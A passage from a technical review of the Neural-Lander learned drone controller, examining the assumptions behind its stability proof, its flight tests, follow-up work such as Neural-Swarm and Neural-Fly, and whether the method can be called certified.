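Shi and colleagues defend the assumption by citing evidence that neural networks predict well on unseen cases drawn from almost the same distribution as their training data. That evidence makes it reasonable to expect small errors on average, but ε_m is the largest error anywhere in the set. In their conclusion, they write that the stability guarantee "also implies generalization to unseen domains". But the theorem assumes that the error is bounded, so it cannot be evidence that the error stays bounded in unseen domains.

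Several of the same researchers soon addressed the gap. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) derives a worst-case error bound that grows with distance from the training data, as in the (γ + L_f)·d formula above. Near the ground, such a bound requires closely spaced training data. Suppose the network's error is at most 0.1 N at every training point, its output can change by at most 0.5 N per metre, and the true force changes by 7.5 N per metre. Certifying ε_m = 0.3 N then requires every height the drone visits to be within 0.2/8 = 0.025 m of a training point, even if the force depends only on height. Shi and colleagues trained on manoeuvres down to 5 cm, so a landing goes below the range they report.

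Zhang and colleagues used a simple feedback controller with a network as a stand-in for Neural-Lander. They trained the network on landings over flat ground, then tested the controller in other conditions. With a slope near the landing spot, the average height error rose from 2.49 to 3.74 cm, and the standard deviation from 0.15 to 1.88 cm. In fast figure-of-eight flights near the ground, the learned correction made the controller less accurate, with an error of 5.47 cm compared with 4.08 cm without the network. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows a larger error when ε_m is larger.

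### Staying inside the set

Shi and colleagues describe the controller as "globally exponentially stable under bounded learning errors". "Global" normally means that the result holds from any starting state, but ε_m is a maximum over a bounded set, and the proof doesn't show that the drone stays in that set. If a gust throws the drone outside it, the third assumption no longer applies, so the stability result no longer follows.

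The proof could be completed for drones that start close enough to their path, which would still be a useful local guarantee. Step 6 implies that ‖s‖ stays below its starting value plus its final bound. If that total is 0.3 m/s and the drone starts within 15 cm of its path, it stays within 15 cm of the path and within 0.6 m/s of the planned velocity. The result is then sound if the error bound holds throughout that region, for all the attitudes and commands that occur there.

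Landing is more complicated because a 15 cm region around the touchdown point extends below the floor. On contact, the floor pushes on the drone with a force that neither the nominal model nor the proof includes separately.

Other theorems state the restriction explicitly. Liu and colleagues assume in theirs that the state lies in a bounded set. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) requires the flight path to stay within such a set and the initial error to lie in a neighbourhood of zero. Even then, its tracking bound holds only with a stated probability.

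### How fast the commands change

Under the second assumption, the command cannot change when s is zero. This fails in ordinary flight, because a drone that is following its path perfectly still has to change its thrust whenever the desired acceleration changes. For a 1.47 kg drone, a change of 0.5 m/s² between updates requires a thrust change of about 0.7 N.

Shi and colleagues offer an intuitive argument for the assumption. They put the position controller's update rate at about 10 times a second, the attitude controller's at more than 100 and the motor-speed controller's at more than 5,000. They therefore treat the drone's state as nearly constant while the command settles, which gives

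Δu_k ≤ σ(B₀⁻¹)·(L_a·Δu_{k−1} + c)

where Δu_k is the size of the latest change in command and c is a small constant. Repeating this inequality does bring Δu down, but to a fixed level of σ(B₀⁻¹)·c/(1 − σ(B₀⁻¹)·L_a), not to a multiple of ‖s‖. The argument supports a different assumption from the one in the theorem.

Shi's thesis offers that alternative. If each change in command is at most a constant ρ̄, the radius of the error ball becomes

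(ε_m + L_a·ρ̄) / ( λ_min(Λ)·λ_min(K_v) )

and the condition that λ_min(K_v) exceed L_a·ρ is no longer needed. With ρ̄ = 0.2 N and the earlier values, the radius is 0.4/12, or about 0.033 m. The practical difference is small, but the old command now acts like extra learning error that never disappears. Even a perfect network would leave a ball of about 8 mm. This version is easier to defend, though Shi presents it only as a remark after the main theorem, and O'Connell keeps the 2019 assumption in his thesis.

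An engineer can also enforce a constant limit, as Zhang and colleagues do in their controller by capping the change in command at each step. While the cap is active, the rotors don't deliver the force that the control law specifies, and a complete proof has to count the difference as a disturbance.

### Attitude and motors

The position proof assumes the controller can set the rotor force directly, but the drone has to turn first to change the force's direction. At 14.4 N of thrust, a 2-degree tilt error makes the sideways force wrong by about 0.5 N, more than the 0.3 N allowed for learning error in the example.

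Shi and colleagues argue that the attitude controller tracks its target to within a bounded error as long as the unmodelled torques are bounded. Adding the resulting force error to ε_m would widen the ball in the example to 0.8/10 = 0.08 m. Most of that would be sideways drift, not height error. Shi acknowledges in his thesis that the arrangement relies on the attitude controller being able to follow any command from the position controller, and says it may not suit acrobatic manoeuvres such as flips. It suits gentle landings much better, although the levelling torque that Yang and colleagues measured near the ground is a reason for caution.

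*Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) addresses the lag. Its controller differentiates the learned force to predict how the drone will need to turn, and sends that prediction to the attitude controller.

Motors also add delay. The electronics adjust each motor more than 5,000 times a second, but the propeller takes longer to change speed. In a later chapter of his thesis, O'Connell gives typical figures for a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0: 100 Hz for the position controller, 500 Hz for the attitude controller and only 20 Hz for the motors. The Intel Aero is larger and its figures may differ, but the theorem has no term for motor delay.

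### The claim to be first

Shi and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, Neural-Lander was the first nonlinear feedback controller based on a deep neural network to have stability guarantees and allow "arbitrarily large neural nets". Among the work they cite, the 2017 method by Berkenkamp and others already had a stability proof, so the claim to be first depends on allowing networks of any size. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2017 method relied on its grid of states and on whatever Lipschitz constant the network had.

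The condition about size is correct in a limited sense. The theorem does not include the number of layers or weights, and spectral normalization can hold a network of any size to the same Lipschitz limit. But the proof does not use the network's internal structure, so it would work equally well for a polynomial or a lookup table with the same Lipschitz limit and the same ε_m. Any effect of the network's size on its accuracy is included in ε_m, which Shi and colleagues assumed and did not calculate.

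## Flight tests and later use of the method

Shi and colleagues flew all their tests indoors, with the same 1.47 kg Intel Aero drone and 17-camera motion-capture system they had used to collect the training data. The drone's onboard Linux computer ran the controller and the network in real time. Most of the error figures appear only as labels on plots, and Shi reproduces these plots in his thesis.

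### Take-off and landing

In the first test, Shi and colleagues commanded the drone to rise to 1 metre and then return to the floor. Each command changed the target height all at once. They plotted the mean and spread of 10 trajectories.

The baseline controller left the drone 0.13 m above the floor, while Neural-Lander brought it all the way down. Neural-Lander also reduced sideways drift. The average error fell by 90 per cent along the x axis, from 0.072 to 0.007 m, but by only 34 per cent along the y axis, from 0.032 to 0.021 m.

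A final height error of zero is also weak evidence of a good landing, because the floor would stop the drone at zero even if the controller pushed it down too hard. Shi and colleagues describe the landings as smooth but do not report touchdown speed, which would distinguish a soft landing from a hard one.

One version of the paper includes an integral term in Neural-Lander's control law, but the version in Shi's thesis omits it. If the drone flew with that term, it could explain part of the improvement.

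The second test makes this unlikely. Shi and colleagues replaced the four-layer network with simpler models and measured the height error after landing:

| Model of the residual force | Height error |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 m |
| A constant | 0.08 m |
| A linear function of the inputs | 0.07 m |
| Four-layer network | 0 |

An integral term would have kept correcting until the remaining errors of 7 and 8 cm disappeared, so these flights probably did not use one.

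The constant model also caused a significant error during take-off, presumably because a single value cannot be right both near the floor and in open air. The linear model did only slightly better on landing, which is consistent with ground effect increasing steeply and nonlinearly near the floor. The comparison is good evidence that the controller needs a nonlinear model, but weaker evidence that it needs a deep network, because Shi and colleagues did not report flights with a smaller network or with the classical ground-effect formula in the same controller. They also did not say how many flights they made with each model.

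### Across the edge of a table

In the hardest test, the drone flew an ellipse every 10 seconds, passing very close above a table for part of each lap. The drone gained or lost most of the extra lift each time it crossed the table's edge. Shi and colleagues used the second network, whose inputs include horizontal position, for this test.

| Measure | Baseline | Neural-Lander | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
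| Mean x error | 0.126 m | 0.079 m | 37% |
| Mean y error | 0.061 m | 0.052 m | 15% |
| Mean height error | 0.153 m | 0.027 m | 82% |
| Variation in height | 0.026 m | 0.014 m | 46% |

The plot labels the last row "variance", but the unit is metres, so it is probably a standard deviation. If so, most of the baseline's height error was a nearly constant offset of about 15 cm, with a few centimetres of variation around it. Integral terms are best at removing steady offsets, so the integral variant might have closed much of the 82 per cent gap, but its figures are missing. The fall in variation from 2.6 to 1.4 cm is better evidence that the network helped with the edge itself.

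Shi and colleagues also mapped the vertical force that each network predicted at different horizontal positions. Only the map from the network with spectral normalization showed the table's edge clearly. This is a little surprising, since limiting a network's sensitivity should blur a sharp edge. The other network may have fitted so much noise that the edge was hard to see.

In his lecture, Shi notes that for this test the team had to collect new data from flights near the table and retrain the network. Because the inputs include position in the room, the network learned the effect of one table in one place. If someone moved the table, the controller would still correct for lift that was no longer there.

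Shi and colleagues did not test Neural-Lander in wind, outdoors or on a second type of drone. They left tests in wind from an array of fans to future work. They criticized adaptive controllers, which estimate the residual force during flight, for responding slowly, but did not fly one. Several of them later addressed these gaps.

### Forces between drones

*Neural-Swarm* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to small drones flying close together. Air from an upper drone pushes down on a lower one. When two 34-gram Crazyflie drones hover 30 cm apart, the lower one effectively loses about 9 grams of thrust. Earlier practice was to keep such drones about 60 cm apart vertically.

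The number of neighbours can change, so a network with a fixed list of inputs would be awkward. Shi, Hönig and colleagues used two networks, φ and ρ:

f̂_a = ρ( φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … )

Each x is the position and velocity of one neighbour relative to the drone. The controller applies φ to each neighbour, adds the results, and uses ρ to turn the sum into a vertical force. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and the same two networks work for any number of drones.

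Collecting data was difficult because the downwash pushed the drones apart. The team first flew two drones without a learned correction, trained a model, and used it to fly them closer together. They then repeated the process with more drones.

In the main test, drones at different heights swapped sides, briefly lining up one above another. The team flew each case six times and recorded the worst height error. With networks trained on flights of up to four drones, this error fell from the baseline controller's 9.4 cm to 2.4 cm for two drones, and from 31.4 cm to 15.0 cm for five. The baseline had an integral term this time, making the comparison more demanding than Neural-Lander's.

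The same test shows that a learned correction can increase error outside its training data. With networks trained only on pairs of drones, the worst error in a four-drone swap was 29.4 cm, compared with 20.9 cm for the baseline.

Neural-Swarm kept spectral normalization and a stability proof, but the connection between them became looser. The inputs no longer include the rotor commands, so the controller has no circular equation to solve. The new error ball has radius

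d_m / ( λ_min(Λ)²·λ_min(K) )

where K is the feedback gain and d_m is the fastest rate at which the learning error can change. The network's Lipschitz constant does not appear. Limiting it still helps indirectly, because the prediction then changes less abruptly as the drones move. But Shi, Hönig and colleagues assume a value for d_m, much as the Neural-Lander proof assumes ε_m.

*Neural-Swarm2* (2020) extended the method to teams of two to sixteen drones of two sizes, and at least halved the worst height error. It also modelled ground effect again, by treating the ground as a special kind of neighbour. The largest team flew with a minimum vertical gap of 24 cm. A path planner also used the predicted forces to reject routes on which one drone would push too hard on another. In his lecture, Shi credits the Neural-Swarm work with stability and safety guarantees.

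### Changing wind

The Neural-Lander network stays fixed during flight, so it cannot respond to wind that it has no way of measuring. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the prediction into two parts:

f̂ = φ(x)·a

The team trained the network φ in advance to represent aerodynamic patterns common to all winds. The coefficients in *a* indicate how strongly each pattern applies in the current wind. During flight, the controller continuously updates these coefficients using the drone's distance from its path and the difference between the last force prediction and the force inferred from the drone's motion. Updating a few coefficients takes far less computation than retraining a whole network.

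The training data totaled 12 minutes of flight in six wind conditions. The team trained a second network to limit the information φ encoded about the particular wind.

In wind-tunnel tests with winds of up to 12.1 m/s, Neural-Fly's average tracking error was 66 per cent lower than that of a conventional nonlinear controller. It was also 42 per cent lower than that of L1 and 35 per cent lower than that of INDI, two adaptive methods that estimate the leftover force directly from recent measurements, which introduces a delay. A version of Neural-Fly without the trained network performed about as well as L1 and INDI, so most of the advantage over them seems to come from the learned patterns.

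The Neural-Fly tests included a comparison with adaptive control, which the Neural-Lander tests lacked, but for fast flight in wind rather than landing. O'Connell and colleagues also flew outdoors without motion capture, and found that using a network trained on a different drone reduced accuracy only slightly. Like Neural-Lander, Neural-Fly uses spectral normalization and has a proof of exponential stability.

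### Collecting data without an expert pilot

Neural-Lander's training data came from a skilled human pilot. Liu and colleagues looked for a way to let a drone collect its own data, starting with slow landings and working up to fast ones. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. For each candidate landing path, predict the residual force and the uncertainty of that prediction.
2. Use the uncertainty to estimate how far the drone might stray from the path.
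3. Discard any path on which the drone might touch down faster than 1 m/s.
4. Fly the fastest path that remains, add the new data and retrain the model.

They tested this only in simulation, using the network from Neural-Lander as the true aerodynamics. The landings became faster with each round and ended up faster than those with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method for making predictions with uncertainty estimates.

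Liu and colleagues kept spectral normalization and proved error bounds for states outside the training data. Those bounds are hard to evaluate, so the procedure instead uses the largest standard deviation that the model predicts along the path. A normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time, so this offers much less protection than a worst-case bound. It also depends on the accuracy of the model's uncertainty estimates.

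### Use by other groups

Two groups outside the original team have recently run versions of Neural-Lander. In the landing tests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested a stand-in for it alongside their own controller with an added observer. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared Neural-Lander with their own method in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026). Their observer is a neural network that infers the disturbance from the difference between the drone's predicted and measured motion, so it needs no recorded forces.

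They compared three controllers in a simulation with ground effect:

| Controller | Landing error | Take-off error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 2.20 m | 0.126 m |
| PID with Neural-Lander | 0.57 m | 0.244 m |
| PID with neural observer | 0.15 m | 0.0002 m |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, Neural-Lander cut the landing error by about three quarters but nearly doubled the take-off error. They conclude that it is specific to one task and needs new data and training whenever conditions change. The table experiment supports this conclusion for changed surroundings. The poor take-off result, however, may reflect their choice of training data, because Shi and colleagues trained one network on varied flight and used it for both take-off and landing. The two teams' tests also seem to have been very different, since the conventional controller's landing error was 2.20 m in Wang and colleagues'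 test and 0.13 m when Shi and colleagues measured it on a real drone.

The formation-flight controller in *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* also uses a learned force model, but the model's only inputs are the drones' positions and velocities. Because thrust is not an input, the controller can calculate the required thrust directly. Its designers also added a simple physical model of downwash, so that the network had less to learn. They needed under 30 seconds of training data and cut the average tracking error by 31 per cent compared with a controller that ignored the interaction between drones. However, such a model cannot represent a force that changes with rotor speed when position and velocity stay the same, and the Neural-Lander network did learn such a dependence near the ground.

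Other recent work shares the broader approach of adding a learned correction to standard equations, without necessarily owing anything to Neural-Lander:

- *Learned Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion for Quadrotors with and without Slung Payloads* (2025) predicts residual forces without measuring rotor speeds. Its flight performance was comparable to that of INDI, which relies on those measurements, and its force estimates were smoother.
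- *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) updates the learned correction during flight. It trains the network to predict the drone's next state, which avoids the noisy acceleration labels that Neural-Lander needed.

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) still uses a simple formula for ground effect in its quadrotor example, modeling it as a thrust ratio that depends on rotor radius and height.

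El Mabsout's objection to the assumed error bound remains the main theoretical criticism from outside researchers. Wang and colleagues' comparison raises a practical one, that the quality of the correction depends on how closely the current flight matches the training flights.

### Is it "certified"?

In control theory, a certificate is a checkable condition on the finished system that implies the desired property. Wang and colleagues provide one for their observer. They build a large matrix from the trained network's weights and adjust the weights until all the matrix's eigenvalues are negative. This guarantees that the estimation error shrinks towards a small region from any starting error, provided the disturbance changes no faster than an assumed rate. Training and checking a network with 576 neurons took about 15 minutes, while a standard solver failed at that size.

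By this standard, the sensitivity of Neural-Lander's network is certified, because anyone with the weights can compute the spectral norms, multiply them, and confirm that the sensitivity stays below the limit. The tracking guarantee is conditional, because the bound on the tracking error depends on ε_m, which can't be calculated from the weights. Wang and colleagues' certificate also has conditions, and it covers only the observer's estimates.

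In aviation, certification also means a regulator's approval of an aircraft or its equipment. A few indoor tests on one drone are far from enough for that approval.

### Shi's later work

Shi now leads a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University that does much of its work on humanoid robots and still uses learned corrections. In his Caltech lecture, he distinguished corrections to a robot's equations of motion, as in Neural-Lander, from corrections to its actions. *ASAP* (2025), by He, Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA, uses corrections to actions.

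The team first trained a humanoid in simulation to copy human movements, then recorded what the real robot did. They used the recordings to learn a correction to the simulated robot's actions that made the simulation match reality more closely. They then trained the controller further in the corrected simulation. The real robot runs the resulting controller without the correction.

Neural-Lander's control law includes the learned force as a separate term, which made a short stability proof possible. The *ASAP* controller is itself a neural network, and He, Gao and colleagues support it with experiments rather than a stability theorem. Shi had listed end-to-end guarantees for learning and control as a topic for future work in his thesis.
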